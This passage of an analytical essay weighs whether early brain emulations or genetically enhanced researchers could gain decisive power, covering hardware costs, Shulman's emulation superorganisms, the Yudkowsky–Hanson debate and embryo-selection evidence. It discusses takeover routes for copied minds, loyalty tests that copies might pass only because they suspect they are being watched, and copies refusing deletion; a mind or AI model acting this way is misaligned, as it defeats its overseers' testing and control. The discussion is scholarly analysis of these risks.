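The low end of the range also depends on pruning synapses. Three to five petabytes would fill 37,500 to 62,500 chips, which is close to or above djbinder's upper figure of 40,000. djbinder reaches the central figure of 20,000 by assuming that an emulation could do without many of its weakest synapses, and the figure of 10,000 by assuming even heavier pruning. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model would still work after this, let alone think like the same person, so 40,000 chips is the safer assumption for a faithful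 copy of a chosen researcher.

Djbinder considers the overhead of sending signals between chips the largest unknown in the calculation. Published tests of the more efficient method used a single GPU, and no one has measured how it performs across tens of thousands.

No one knows how much biological detail an emulation needs, either. In the simplest models that Zanichelli and colleagues discuss, a neuron takes as few as 4 to 40 operations per simulated millisecond, while more realistic ones can take over a thousand. Simple neurons would mainly make the emulation faster, because the neuron calculations take up the 11 microseconds in each step. They would reduce the cost much less, because the computer would still have to store all the synapses. More detail would raise the cost, and simulating every molecule in a brain is not feasible.

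Michael Andregg, whose background is in nanotechnology and optical computing, was more optimistic in *How much compute is needed to run a human brain emulation* (2023), a talk at the Foresight Institute's workshop. He suggested that running an emulation may be easier than people assume, especially if it needs to reproduce only the brain's circuits, but he too regarded connectivity as a significant challenge.

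An ordinary neural network trained to imitate the emulation would need much less computing power. Djbinder cites an estimate by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith that 10¹⁵ operations per second may be enough to match what the brain does, several hundred times fewer than the emulation would use. Djbinder thinks such a network could probably copy a person's next few seconds of behaviour, but doubts that it could reproduce how their beliefs and memories develop over months or years. A group that wanted decades of original research from a trusted person would need the network to reproduce that development.

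The price of $2 per chip-hour is now too low. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that one-year rental contracts for H100s rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By mid-October, an index of actual transactions was at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At $2.74, one emulation would cost about $27,000 to $110,000 an hour.

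Newer chips would not obviously lower the cost. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so about 11,000 of them could replace 40,000 H100s. But EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a late-November price of $10.85 an hour per B300. At that price, the emulation would cost about $120,000 an hour, slightly more than on H100s.

### A hundred emulations for a year

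A hundred emulations would need one to four million H100s. Running them continuously for a year would cost about $17.5 billion to $70 billion at djbinder's price, and $24 billion to $96 billion at October's transaction price. The group would use 2.5% to 10% of the world's AI computing power, based on the forecast djbinder uses of 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Two million chips, with their servers and cooling, would draw roughly two or three gigawatts, about the output of two or three large nuclear reactors, so the group would find it hard to work in secret.

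At five times human speed, the hundred emulations would do at most 500 researcher-years of work in that year. Running them on 20,000 chips each would cost about $35 billion, close to the $33 billion a year that davidad's project would spend on creating emulations. For $35 billion, more than 80,000 human researchers could be paid $400,000 each. Djbinder similarly compares hourly costs. A senior knowledge worker costs about $200, while an hour of an emulation's thinking would cost $8,000 to $40,000, or 40 to 200 times as much.

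On these figures, early emulations would do less work per dollar than the humans they were copied from, far short of the productivity gain Christiano thought a small group would need to outcompete the rest of the world. They could still be worth the money if the people copied had a rare talent, because no one could use $35 billion to hire 80,000 researchers as good as the best one. They could also finish a long chain of reasoning sooner, which hiring more people often doesn't achieve. But neither advantage would let the group outproduce a large company, let alone a large country.

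### The lead that early emulations would have

If an emulated researcher thought at five times human speed, and a tenth of the work was waiting that could not be sped up, it could do about 14 years of ordinary research during a four-year lead, or about three and a half years during a one-year lead. A hundred emulations could do about 1,400 researcher-years of work in four years, at a cost of about $140 billion if each used 20,000 chips at djbinder's price.

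Faster thinking alone may not be enough to solve alignment. Yudkowsky doubts that even 30 to 50 years would be enough without smarter researchers, and faster copies of today's researchers would be no smarter. Even a thousandfold speed-up would give them only about 40 years' worth of work if a tenth of that work could not be sped up. In his view, emulation would help mainly if it also made the researchers smarter, or if nearly all the work were theoretical.

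Cheaper hardware would increase the number of emulations before it increased their speed. Hardware prices would have to fall by a factor of about 350 for a hundred emulations to cost $100 million a year, which a wealthy nonprofit could afford. If prices halved every two years, this would take about 17 years, but the price of renting an H100 has risen over the past year. Faster chips would also shorten the experiments that the researchers have to wait for. Much higher speeds would require faster connections between chips, simpler models of neurons or specialised machines.

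Abundant hardware would also help the group's rivals. Bostrom notes, in Grace's summary, that hardware progress improves the chances of small projects, which he expects to care less about safety. If computing power were cheap enough to run thousands of fast emulations, a second project would need only a working method and a scanned brain to run its own. The first group would gain more subjective years from each calendar year, but its lead might last fewer calendar years.

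## Whether copies of one researcher could act as a single power

A thousand fast emulations would not act as a single power if each wanted something different. Employees argue about pay, hide their mistakes and leave for competitors, and emulated employees might do the same. People who expect emulation to produce a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, have suggested two ways to overcome this problem. Either one emulation improves itself until nobody can match it, or many copies of one person cooperate so closely that they behave like a single agent.

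### One emulation that improves itself

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, describes a "transcending upload", a scenario in which emulation arrives before human-level AI. An emulated mind would be much easier to enhance than a biological one, because its operators could run it faster, give it more computing power or streamline its design. Beyond some point, the enhanced mind might work out how to make itself smarter, and the smarter version would be even better at doing so. If this happened suddenly, one emulation could become superhuman while everyone else stayed at roughly the human level. It might then invent powerful technologies and, if it wanted to, stop anyone else from uploading. Bostrom counts this as an existential disaster even though intelligent life would survive, because the future might reflect one selfish person's preferences.

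The gains from self-improvement can grow without limit only if each improvement leads to enough further improvement. Yudkowsky explained this condition in November 2008, during a debate with Robin Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. An optimising compiler is a program that makes other programs run faster. Suppose it makes itself 20% faster and uses the time saved to look for more improvements. The next version is 24% faster than the original and the one after that 24.8%, but no version gets past 25%, because each round gains a fifth as much as the round before. In general, if every gain leads to a further gain k times as large, the total is 1/(1 − k) times the first gain, as long as k is below 1. Once k reaches 1, there is no ceiling. In the first nuclear reactor, where k was the average number of new fissions each fission caused, a k of 1.0006 was enough to double the reaction's intensity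 every two minutes.

Nobody knows what k would be for an emulated person redesigning their own brain. It would probably start below 1, since even a brilliant neuroscientist doesn't know which changes would make a brain smarter. Yudkowsky himself thought emulations would be hard to modify without superhuman intelligence. In *The Age of Em*, a book about a society of emulations, Hanson (2016) assumes that people will understand brains too poorly to make more than a limited set of tweaks.

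Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about what cheaper emulations would imply. Hanson expected engineers to cut the cost of the first ones by several orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky replied that anyone who could do this without driving the emulations insane would also know how to upgrade them. Hanson answered that the first emulations would probably simulate far more detail than they needed. Leaving out unnecessary detail takes less understanding than designing a better mind, so cheap emulations could arrive long before ones that transcend human intelligence.

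In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue from earlier evolutionary transitions that a similar idea, that AI will become a single titanic mind, is "almost certainly wrong". But one of those transitions joined single cells into bodies, whose cells routinely die for the good of the whole, and Shulman thinks something similar could happen to emulations.

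### Shulman's superorganism

Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Most of its advantages over a group of self-interested emulations come from its ability to copy and delete its members freely.

The copies could always work at their best, whereas people get tired, distracted and bored, and need sleep. An emulation could save its state regularly and find the saved state in which it was most productive. A copy started from that state would do each short job, and the operator would then delete that copy to make room for a fresh one. For a longer job, the emulation would first learn what it needed to know, save itself again and start copies from there. Shulman expects this to multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than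 about an hour.

Hanson largely agrees. In *The Age of Em*, short-lived copies called "spurs" do most of the work and cut costs by a factor of two or three, although whatever a spur learns is lost when it ends. Even after a threefold saving, an hour of thinking by one of the first emulations would cost 13 to 67 times as much as an hour of a senior knowledge worker's time, by djbinder's figures.

A superorganism could also experiment on itself by teaching thousands or millions of copies in different ways, using the most successful ones as the template for the next generation, and deleting the rest. It could alter the emulation software to imitate drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Most of these changes would leave a copy impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help. Some discoveries would work only on the person they came from, so a lineage that kept experimenting would pull further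 ahead of the others. But at 10,000 to 40,000 chips per emulation, even a thousand copies would need between a quarter and all of the world's AI computing power.

Operators could test a copy's loyalty by questioning it exhaustively, putting it in staged situations and watching its simulated brain directly. Any copy started from a tested state would begin with the same motives. However, people may behave well only because they suspect a test. Hanson expects emulations in unusual situations to wonder whether they are in a simulation, and to be especially reliable as a result. A perfect record might therefore reflect caution as well as loyalty, and the caution would disappear once the copies knew that nobody could still be testing them.

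Even loyal copies might change their values as they had different experiences. Shulman proposes that members agree in advance to be deleted after a limited time and replaced by fresh copies of the same saved state. This works for short jobs, but an emulation reset every evening can't learn anything that takes longer than a day. Frequent resetting would deliberately give it the memory problem of the patient H.M., who couldn't form lasting memories of new events. Copies could leave notes for their successors, but each new copy would have to read them from the beginning.

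With enough copies, a superorganism could staff an army, bureaucracy and police force with people who think alike. Shulman suggests that there might be one copy for each of a country's other residents. The copies could enforce a ban on dangerous weapons or uphold a liberal constitution, but they could also maintain a permanent tyranny. A guard can begin every shift with the same knowledge, so resetting is much less of a problem here, and the argument is stronger for policing than for research. But watching ten million people one to one would take at least 100 billion H100s, about 2,500 times the forecast world total.

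Shulman expects competition to favour superorganisms once hardware is cheap. Owners would keep making copies as long as an emulation could earn more than the rent on its computer. This would push wages down and rents up until the two were about equal. Even a slightly more productive lineage could then outbid the rest for hardware. A country could forbid this, but its economy might fall behind one that allowed it. Shulman thinks an emulation economy might double every few weeks, so a small difference in growth could soon become a large difference in military power.

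### A war that kills 90% of the winners

Superorganisms might also be harder to deter. Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Whichever attacks first will destroy the other completely, but retaliation will kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. If those inhabitants care mainly about their own survival, they won't attack, because each faces a 90% chance of death. For a superorganism, the loss would be no worse than its everyday deletions. It could use the spoils of war to build new hardware and replace the members it lost.

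At the growth rates Shulman has in mind, the economy could grow back from 10% of its former size very quickly. That takes a little over three doublings, or about ten weeks if it doubles every three weeks. Shulman's example shows how a whole society could become indifferent to nuclear retaliation in the way Pimpale mentioned.

The superorganism would still lose most of its computers, factories and power stations, and an enemy who understood the superorganism would target them. Hanson notes in *The Age of Em* that emulations needn't fear death but would still fear the destruction war causes.

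The example also depends on nearly everyone in the country belonging to a superorganism. If a hundred emulated researchers lived in a country of 300 million ordinary people, almost all the dead would be people nobody could restore. The researchers might accept that if they cared only about their project, but the government and armed forces would have no reason to. So a small group would gain little of this immunity to deterrence unless it already controlled the country.

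### How the first project could get ahead

Evolution and markets take time, but Shulman had described a faster route to power two years earlier. In Shulman's *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008), the crucial moment comes when running an emulated engineer costs less than hiring a human one. The project then copies its own engineers, who already understand the design. It no longer needs to look for experts, only for more computers to run them on. His model of what happens next is an equation for how fast knowledge grows:

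ds/dt = h × e(s)

Here s is the number of researcher-years the project has put into improving emulation, h is the amount of hardware it has, and e(s) is how many emulated researchers each unit of hardware can run, given what the project knows. If e rises in proportion to s, s doubles at regular intervals. If e rises more slowly, each doubling takes longer than the last, and if it rises faster, each takes less time.

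Shulman says that ten times as much hardware could produce an immediate explosion. In his equation, the extra hardware makes the same progress happen in a tenth of the time, but doesn't change whether progress speeds up or slows down. That could still matter a great deal in a race, since a government that took over a country's data centres might get through the early stages before a rival with ordinary funding had finished the first.

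But early emulations would cost far more than human engineers, so the starting condition is a long way off. In the 2008 debate, the economist James Miller predicted that the first emulation might need hardware worth billions of dollars and take ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one. Everyone would then know that cheap emulations were coming, and Miller expected governments to spend trillions on their own projects. The first group could lose its lead before its copies were cheap enough to start Shulman's process.

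Shulman also described a national project that scans only people it trusts, tests some of their copies to destruction, and puts the others in charge of military robots and surveillance. Once rebellion is no longer a threat, the copies do billions of person-years of research, then extend their control to the rest of the planet. This is the debate's clearest account of how copies could become a singleton, but the copies start with a state's computers and weapons, which a group of safety researchers would not have at the outset.

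### Hanson's reply

Hanson doubted that copies would stay united long enough to act as a single power. "Ever watch twins fight, or ideologues fragment into factions?" he asked. He argued that a project that wanted to make money would choose sane people who could earn high wages, and that such people were unlikely to be fanatically loyal. Shulman replied that a government was unlikely to leave such a technology to the market, and that a company boss might prefer to scan trusted friends and relatives.

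Hanson gave a fuller answer in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He thinks Shulman imagines values as a small file that a large mind can easily copy into all its parts. In a real mind, values may be hard to separate from everything else. As different parts adapt to different circumstances, their values can drift apart, and finding and correcting the differences may take a lot of work. Nature and human history suggest that keeping values shared gets harder as a system grows. The parts of one brain share values more fully than the members of a family, and a firm is more united than a nation.

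Specialisation makes it harder for copies to act as a single power. If one copy spends years studying neural networks and another spends them studying international law, there may be no way to merge the two into a mind that knows both subjects. A superorganism that keeps going back to one saved state must rely on a generalist who does each job worse than a specialist would. If it lets copies specialise, it has to trust copies that have lived different lives. Hanson also suspects that more perfect loyalty would weaken the mind in other ways, perhaps by making it less agile.

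Hanson adds that most of the gains Shulman describes don't require shared values. Farmers have always faced starvation if they couldn't get enough food from their land, and property law was enough to keep that system going. Emulations could improve on it, because a person could agree to the terms before being copied. Each copy would start with certain resources and stop running when it could no longer pay. A superorganism would need property rights anyway to protect itself from other people's copies, and applying the same rules to its own members would require little more. If shared values are worth more among emulations, Hanson expects somewhat larger organisations, but still far smaller than one that covers the world.

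Shulman had argued against the idea of peaceful contracts in *"Evicting" Brain Emulations* (2008). He imagined millions of copies of a programmer called Alice on Google's servers. A new programming language makes their skills obsolete, and copies of Bob will do the work for less. Shulman doubted that the Alices would leave the servers without resisting, especially when most other emulations could expect the same fate. If their owners had enough control to force them off, someone could use that control to create a singleton.

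Hanson answered that ordinary people in many poor societies have put up with starvation, slavery and the killing of the elderly, mostly without a totalitarian government. Owners could install devices that disable rented hardware, spread out copies that will become obsolete at the same time, or teach each lineage several trades so that the lineage outlasts any one trade. They could also let other copies of the same person own the hardware and switch it off.

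Hanson's argument is the stronger one in this exchange, because thousands of owners who can each evict their own tenants have no power to evict one another. But an organisation that already owned most of the hardware could use all his methods at once. His objections are strong against the idea that superorganisms will naturally grow until one rules the world, but weaker against a deliberate attempt by the first project to gain that power before anyone else.

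### A thousand competing clans

Hanson instead expects a society with many powers. In *The Age of Em*, copies of the 1,000 most productive people earn most of the wages. The copies of one person form a clan, which may have billions or trillions of members, according to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of the book. Competition keeps most wages within about a factor of four of what it costs to run an emulation. Members of a clan trust one another more than relatives or identical twins do today, so each clan borrows money, takes legal responsibility and bargains politically as a unit.

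But clan members work alongside members of other clans, in firms and cities that need strong rules against nepotism. The clans form shifting coalitions and spend heavily on lobbying. If all 1,000 clans were the same size, each would have 0.1% of the emulated workforce, and a majority coalition would need 501 clans.

Even in this world, power could become more concentrated than it is now. Hanson thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible, since they could think faster than their subjects and give the most sensitive jobs to short-lived copies of themselves. Rulers could also reassure doubters without revealing secrets. A copy of the ruler could explain everything to a copy of the doubter inside a sealed computer, which could send out only one bit of information, the doubter's yes or no on whether it was convinced. Emulated researchers could use this method to prove their good faith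 to other emulations, but not to a biological president.

Safety researchers also differ from the people in Hanson's book, whom employers choose for their wages. The researchers would share a purpose, and they might see Hanson's competitive world as a disaster to prevent. Shulman argued in the 2008 debate that social democrats, libertarians or utilitarians might run a unified project for this reason, and that the copies would stay united because they knew what would happen if they didn't. Preventing a disaster would give the researchers a stronger motive to cooperate than profit, but they might still disagree about how to prevent it, which is how ideologues usually split.

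### What shared values would and would not solve

Hanson wrote that even people with perfectly matching values might coordinate badly, but did not say what else would get in their way. Wei Dai, who writes about AI and decision-making, asked him and got no answer. Dai's *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) argues that matching values would remove most of the costs that stop companies from growing. For example, managers have to check on staff who would rather do something else, and customers won't tell a monopolist how much a product is worth to them because the monopolist would charge that much. Copies that all want the same outcome could ask one another and believe the answers.

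In the comments, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that large companies also suffer from honest confusion. Shah had wanted some past employers to succeed but found their plans too big and complicated to understand. Dai suggested running each division almost as a separate company, with one chief executive looking for chances to coordinate them. Shah came to think that conflicts of interest cause larger losses than the other problems do, which weakens Hanson's claim that shared values would make organisations only a little bigger.

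Specialisation is still a serious limit. Dai thinks superorganisms made of emulations probably couldn't grow as large as those made of AI systems, because giving each task to the person best at it would bring in many people with different values. Copies of an AI system might specialise and keep the same aim. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel expects AI firms to preserve and share everything that millions of copies learn, but nobody has a method for doing this with emulated brains.

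A team of a hundred copies would largely avoid Hanson's objection about size, since he accepts that small teams can share values and that copies with the same training would coordinate better. The copies would also fear one another less than Bostrom's hundred conspirators, each of whom might lose out to the next majority. If the copies all care about the same outcome for the world, a faction gains nothing by pushing out the rest. But copies that all put the individual first would still compete for the same computers, despite having identical values. One reader of Hanson's post observed that such copies would not make much of a superorganism.

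But a hundred people can't run a country. To govern one, the team would need many more copies, which it couldn't afford on early hardware, or it would have to work through officials, soldiers and companies that don't share its values. Copying could make the group unusually united, but the group would still be too small to staff the army and police force that Shulman describes.

### Whether safety researchers would accept deletion

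The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016) expects little organised rebellion among emulations because employers will choose docile people to emulate. Safety researchers would need almost the opposite temperament. Yudkowsky and Soares want people who can notice their own blind spots, and such people may also question an order to switch themselves off.

Some researchers would still agree to be deleted. Many people who have thought about personal identity, like the philosopher Derek Parfit, care more about the continuity of memories and character than about being the same individual. To them, losing a copy made last night might be like forgetting an evening of drinking. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, slightly more than a third of philosophers thought or leaned towards thinking that a person would survive if a machine destroyed their body and built an identical one elsewhere. Slightly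 fewer thought the person would die. But the survey asked about being replaced by a later copy, whereas a deleted researcher would be survived by copies that had branched off earlier.

Others might accept deletion for the sake of the cause, as a soldier accepts the risk of death. Shulman thinks such a soldier might accept deletion a hundred million times, provided other copies could carry on with her life. A researcher who believes that everyone will die if the project fails might be just as willing. Shulman adds that even a selfish person would want her future copies to care about one another. Someone who is about to become two people, and cares equally about both, does best if neither will sacrifice the other.

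Agreeing beforehand to be reset is easier than going through with it, though, and a good researcher may have an unselfish reason to refuse. Suppose a copy spends a month on a problem and concludes that the team's whole approach is wrong. The others may think its values have changed, but it may have learned something they don't know. Resetting it would end the disagreement either way, so a team that resets its members often enough to stay united will lose some of the discoveries it most needs. Scanning ten different people and making ten copies of each would give the team a better chance of catching mistakes, but the ten sets of copies would have to negotiate with one another like any other colleagues.

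If the researchers refused deletion, they could no longer always work at their peak, and might get only a half or a third as much done for the same $35 billion a year. They would also lose the experiments that depend on discarding failures, and Shulman's main defence against changing values. They could still copy themselves, and the copies would still have the trust that comes from shared memories.

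They could also pause copies instead of deleting them. Hanson suggests offering retired emulations a cheap, slow life in virtual reality. A copy saved on disk would need no processors until someone restarted it, but it would take up three to five petabytes. If a hundred emulations each stored one copy a day for a year, the team would need roughly 110 to 180 exabytes, unless it could save only the differences between copies. It would also owe all 36,500 saved people a chance to resume their lives, which might be a reason to make fewer copies.

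Without regular resets, the copies would become less alike. Over a four-year lead at five times human speed, each would experience twenty years of different work and friendships. Their differences would be greatest after they had gained power, when they had to agree on what to do with whatever they had built.

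## What biologically enhanced researchers could do

Unlike emulations, biologically enhanced researchers could not be copied. Each would think at ordinary speed and do one job at a time, so their only advantage over other people would be greater intelligence. How much power this could bring them depends on how much more intelligent they would be, when they would be ready to work, and how much intelligence helps people gain power.

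Researchers usually express such gains in IQ points. The average IQ is 100, and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people differ, is 15. About one person in 740 scores 145 or more, three standard deviations above the average. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (TsviBT), who works on human intelligence amplification, thinks humanity will need many people seven standard deviations above the average (an IQ of about 205) to get through the arrival of AGI. If IQ followed a bell curve that far out, roughly one person in a trillion would reach that level, so probably nobody ever has.

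### How much embryo selection adds

A clinic that selects for intelligence gives each embryo a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants. Implanting the highest-scoring embryo instead of a random one should raise the child's IQ by roughly

15 × i × √(h²/2)

Here h² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score can predict, and i is how many standard deviations above the average embryo the best one tends to be. With ten embryos, i is 1.54. The formula divides by two because siblings have only half as much genetic variation among them as the whole population.

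The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical post on a genetics blog, uses a large study of siblings to put the ceiling for heritability (h²) at 14%. Selecting from ten embryos would then gain 6 IQ points, which is less than the 8 points by which one person's results typically differ when they take an IQ test twice in a month. The best polygenic score available when the post appeared predicted 4.9% of the variance in IQ, which would give a gain of 3 or 4 points. Gwern's *Embryo selection* reached similar figures in 2016, with a gain of about 3 points at the time and an upper bound of 9.

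Polygenic scores have since improved. Older ones partly reflected the homes children grew up in, so they predicted differences between siblings much less well than differences between unrelated people. In *Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction* (2019), the score for IQ lost 48% of its predictive strength within families. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) tested a new score on more than 5,000 pairs of siblings and found a loss of only about 12%. Corrected for the unreliability of short tests, the score's association with underlying ability within families was about 0.45. Taken at face value, that raises h² to about 0.20 and the gain from selecting among ten embryos to about 7 IQ points. The work has links to Herasight, a company that sells embryo selection, but the findings also held for a score built from public data.

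Companies' numbers can sound more impressive. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that Nucleus's model projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos. If this is the gap between the highest and the lowest, the best embryo is only about 7 points above the average, so the claim is much the same. The American advertising watchdog still found that Nucleus had overstated its accuracy for IQ and other traits, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026). Nucleus plans to appeal.

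Many couples undergoing IVF don't have ten healthy embryos. When Gwern allowed for the eggs, embryos and pregnancies that real patients lose, the gain at 2016 accuracy fell to between 0.4 and 0.7 points. Porneso (2026) adds in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that people with top scores often turn out average. Porneso also reports that the American Society for Reproductive Medicine said in December 2025 that the evidence did not support this kind of screening.

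More embryos would not help much either. *Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025) cites calculations that a couple would need tens of thousands of embryos to shift a trait by one standard deviation. Even with the 2026 score, the formula above gives about 700 embryos. Embryo selection might raise a future researcher's IQ from 140 to 147, which would be useful to the researcher but too small a gain to concern anyone else.

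### Stronger methods and how long they would take

Benson-Tilsen mainly hopes to choose or edit the genome of a cell before it becomes an embryo. One method would put cells through meiosis in a laboratory. Meiosis is the division that shuffles chromosomes to produce eggs and sperm. Technicians would keep the cells with the best genetic scores for IQ and repeat the process. Benson-Tilsen calculates that this could raise the score by ten standard deviations. A score that explains about a ninth of the variation in IQ has a correlation of about a third with IQ, so IQ would rise by a third as much, which is 3.3 standard deviations or about 50 points.

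A child who would otherwise have had an IQ of 130 would then have one of 180, which about one person in 20 million reaches on a bell curve. That is still 25 points short of the target. The calculation assumes that variants keep adding up in combinations no human has ever had. Visscher and colleagues warn that many variants affect several traits at once, and that an embryo edited for an extreme change might not survive. Editing also has to target the variants that cause a difference, and geneticists have identified few of these with certainty.

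Visscher and colleagues expect that editing tens or hundreds of genetic variants will become technically possible in about 30 years. They modelled diseases, not intelligence, and consider it highly uncertain whether the method would ever be practical. Research is advancing, however, and Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*, describes an experiment in which scientists edited human embryos at the single-cell stage.

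Supporters of enhancement hope for faster progress. A comment on Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026; HIA stands for human intelligence amplification) suggests that $200 million to $1 billion might produce a strong method within five or ten years. Another reader guessed 50 years, because a lightly modified generation would have to grow up safely before anyone tried for a gain of 20 or 30 IQ points in the next. Benson-Tilsen's *New cause area* (2026) describes having a way out of the danger from AI in 40 years instead of 50.

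Some of these dates are for the first babies and others are for the first useful adults. If a method worked in 2055, the people born from it would start research around 2080, after about 25 years of growing up and training.

Methods for adults would avoid this delay and let a sponsor enhance people whose character it already knew. For gene editing in adult brains, Benson-Tilsen gives an "optimistic ceiling" of two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. The editing tools would have to reach a great many brain cells without damaging their DNA. By adulthood, many of the relevant genes have also stopped working, and the periods when a child's brain learns most easily have passed.

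Brain implants are further off. Benson-Tilsen estimates that an implant linking distant parts of the brain would need more than a million connections to improve problem-solving much, whereas current implants provide fewer than 10,000. Present electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from, so a hundredfold increase would do a lot of damage. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that these estimates are rough and labels the summary of them a "table of made-up numbers".

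### Whether intelligent people gain power

The evidence that intelligence leads to power is weak. *Intelligence and leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) combined 151 independent samples from 96 sources and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership, or 0.27 after correcting for the narrow range of ability in many samples. Even at 0.27, intelligence accounts for only about 7% of the differences in leadership. Being seen as intelligent was more strongly linked to leadership than doing well on a test. The University of Florida's *In Picking Leaders, Intelligence Secondary To Personality, UF Study Shows* (2004) quotes Judge on Bill Clinton and Ronald Reagan, who had little in common but were both charismatic extroverts.

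If the relationship were causal and stayed the same at every level of intelligence, a gain of 50 IQ points would raise a person's leadership by 0.9 standard deviations. An average leader would become a better leader than about 82% of people, which would help in a career but would not come close to giving them control of a country.

The relationship between intelligence and rated leadership may even turn negative at high IQs. Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, studied 379 middle managers, mostly from seven multinational companies, and gave 171 of them a twelve-minute intelligence test. The managers' leadership was rated by 2,905 subordinates, peers and bosses. Ratings rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell, and the decline was statistically significant by about 128.

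Simonton had predicted a peak of this kind in 1985. He reasoned that a leader must be intelligent enough to solve problems and withstand criticism from rivals, but not so intelligent that followers can't understand the solutions. Balancing these requirements puts the ideal leader's IQ about 18 points above the group's average. By that rule, a person with an IQ of 180 would be best suited to lead people who average 162. Enhanced researchers might therefore lead other people poorly, though they could lead one another well.

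This study provides little evidence about the very top of the range. If the managers' scores followed a bell curve, only about ten of the 171 scored 128 or more. The ratings also measured how the managers came across, not what they achieved. Antonakis and colleagues mention research in which the most brilliant American presidents performed better in office but won their elections by the narrowest margins.

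Achievement doesn't seem to fall off in the same way. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed Americans who scored in the top 1% in mathematical reasoning at about age 13. Even within that 1%, those with higher scores later earned more doctorates and patents. Doctorates and patents bring standing in a field, but they don't give people control over others.

In the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Dai concluded that intelligence does surprisingly little for a person's grasp of strategy. His evidence was that almost none of the people with an IQ above 145 work on the danger from AI. He first put their number at 11 million and later at several million. If he is right, greater intelligence would help researchers less with gaining power, or knowing what to do with it, than with mathematics.

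All of this evidence comes from the normal human range. The managers had an average IQ of about 111, and no study can include people with an IQ of 205. A study of how intelligence affects which chimpanzees lead their groups would not have predicted what humans could do. Seven standard deviations is a much smaller step than the one from chimpanzees to humans, but nobody knows at what point the pattern seen in the normal range would stop holding.

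### Why a takeover looks unlikely

The first obstacle is that enhanced researchers would be few, and each would have only one working life. If each of a hundred did as much as a hundred ordinary researchers, together they would match a workforce of 10,000. Running a hundred emulations for a year might cost $35 billion, which would pay for 80,000 ordinary researchers. Enhanced researchers would presumably have ideas that no number of ordinary people could have, but they would still need laboratories, factories and money to act on those ideas.

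Everyone else would also have plenty of warning. Suppose a government produces its first strongly enhanced children in 2035 and a rival copies the method five years later. The first group would begin work around 2060 and the second around 2065, so the rival would have started catching up 20 years before the first group did any research. A five-year lead would give the first group only five years of thinking, whereas fast emulations might do centuries of thinking in that time.

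The children might not form a group. A person born in 2035 as part of a plan to solve alignment might choose a different career. Those who went into AI would get offers from rival companies, and Benson-Tilsen expects the companies building the largest AI systems to recruit them especially hard. They would also have different parents, temperaments and politics, and would lack the shared memories that would help copies of an emulated researcher trust one another.

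Enhancing adults would weaken several of these points. A sponsor could enhance, perhaps in secret, a hundred people who already shared a purpose, and they could start work as soon as they recovered. However, the methods that work on adults either have the smallest potential gains or are the furthest from being technically feasible.

### Why some people still worry

Benson-Tilsen (2025) argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that human intelligence amplification would probably make an AI catastrophe less likely. One supporting argument applies only if amplification is widely available. The majority in a society can usually restrain people who do dangerous things because it has more power than they do, and it still could if everyone became more capable. If only a few people have access, a dangerous minority might seize the technology, or those who have it might stop respecting other people's rules.

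Benson-Tilsen assumes open access because limiting amplification to morally good people would be largely infeasible and ethically fraught. Benson-Tilsen allows that a restricted version might be easier to defend as a way of reducing the danger from AI. But the argument about majorities does not apply to a plan to enhance a few chosen safety researchers. Even open access would begin with few people, since the first treatments would be expensive and many parents would wait to see how other people's children turned out.

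The second part of the analysis lists reasons why amplification might make things worse. Benson-Tilsen doesn't believe all of them, but takes some seriously. One is that a large early cohort might become a close community whose members could make the same mistakes and fail to correct one another, while the rest of society trusted them too much. They might be unusually good at persuading governments to let them build AGI, but wrong about whether it was safe.

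Ordinary people would also find enhanced researchers hard to supervise. Benson-Tilsen says it would be hard to understand what they are doing, notice when they are mistaken or lying, and punish them if they break the rules. On Simonton's theory, people may refuse to be led by a researcher whose reasoning they can't follow, but they can't check that reasoning either. At Los Alamos, the government did not need to understand all the physics to control the bomb, because it owned the factories and could see whether a test had worked. It would have much less control over an invention that needed no factory and whose effects only the inventors could predict.

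The enhanced people might also not be typical of humanity. Benson-Tilsen suggests that early users of the technology may be overconfident or inclined to ignore norms, and that some parents may want to enlist their children in a cause. Persecution could make the enhanced people hostile to everyone else. Their judgement might not improve along with their IQ, which Benson-Tilsen compares to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control.

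Backers might gain more than the researchers. A state that had the only enhanced scientists for five or ten years could direct their work and keep the results. A state willing to force enhancement on people might also force them to do the research it wanted. Rival states would have reason to respond while the enhanced children were still growing up, which could be decades before the group had any power of its own. Benson-Tilsen suggests that these rivals might rush to build AGI to avoid being overtaken.

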